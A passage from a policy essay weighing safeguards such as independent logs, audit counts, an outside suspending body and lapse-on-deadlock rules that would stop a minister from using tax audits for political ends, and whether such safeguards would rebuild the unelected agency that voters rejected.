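Several of these measures focus on benefits and services, where Robodebt and similar scandals caused harm. The Californian bill might not have covered tax audits, because they are investigations. Chaney's bill might cover them, since choosing whom to audit looks like a discretionary judgement. O'Keefe is concerned with investigations and prosecutions, where a leader has the most to gain from abuse.

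### Whether this rebuilds what voters rejected

Voters in the example wanted the tax agency to leave them alone. If they get an approving committee, an independent registrar, an outside evaluator and a panel of 50 strangers, they may feel that the old agency has come back with more staff. Trump's 2025 order states the principle that powerful officials "must be supervised and controlled by the people's elected President". Most of the people running these arrangements would be unelected, and many would be the kind of experts voters had just rejected. The rules could also protect the last government's choices, since a new minister would need permission to change them.

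This is a fair complaint against adopting all the arrangements together, because a government that did so would struggle to change anything before the next election.

This argument is much weaker against a version that requires consent only for some changes, because the minister would need different powers to keep her promise than to commit the abuse. The law can let her leave corner shops alone the same day, as she promised, and change the number of audits or the size of the penalties just as quickly. Consent would be necessary only for grounds that touch on politics, speech or association, and for rules that favour or target named taxpayers, which few voters asked for. An elected legislature would also write these limits and could change them, whereas the old agency answered to nobody outside it for its instructions.

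Three arrangements would probably do most to determine who gains power over audits: a log kept by someone other than the minister, counts of who gets audited, and one outside body that can suspend a ground for audit. They cost little and don't interfere with routine policy.

The law also has to say what happens if that body fails to decide. If the minister's change takes effect after 60 days of silence, she has reason to cause a deadlock. If the change lapses, a deadlock benefits whoever prefers the existing rules, which may be the agency that voters rejected. Letting the change lapse seems less risky for the few politically sensitive grounds, because charities and companies can operate under last year's audit rules for a while.

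These arrangements are harder to enact than to design. Rozenshtein observes that both parties want presidential power when they control the presidency. A government that expects to lose the next election has more reason to accept limits, because its opponents would inherit the audit agent and the list of foreign donors.
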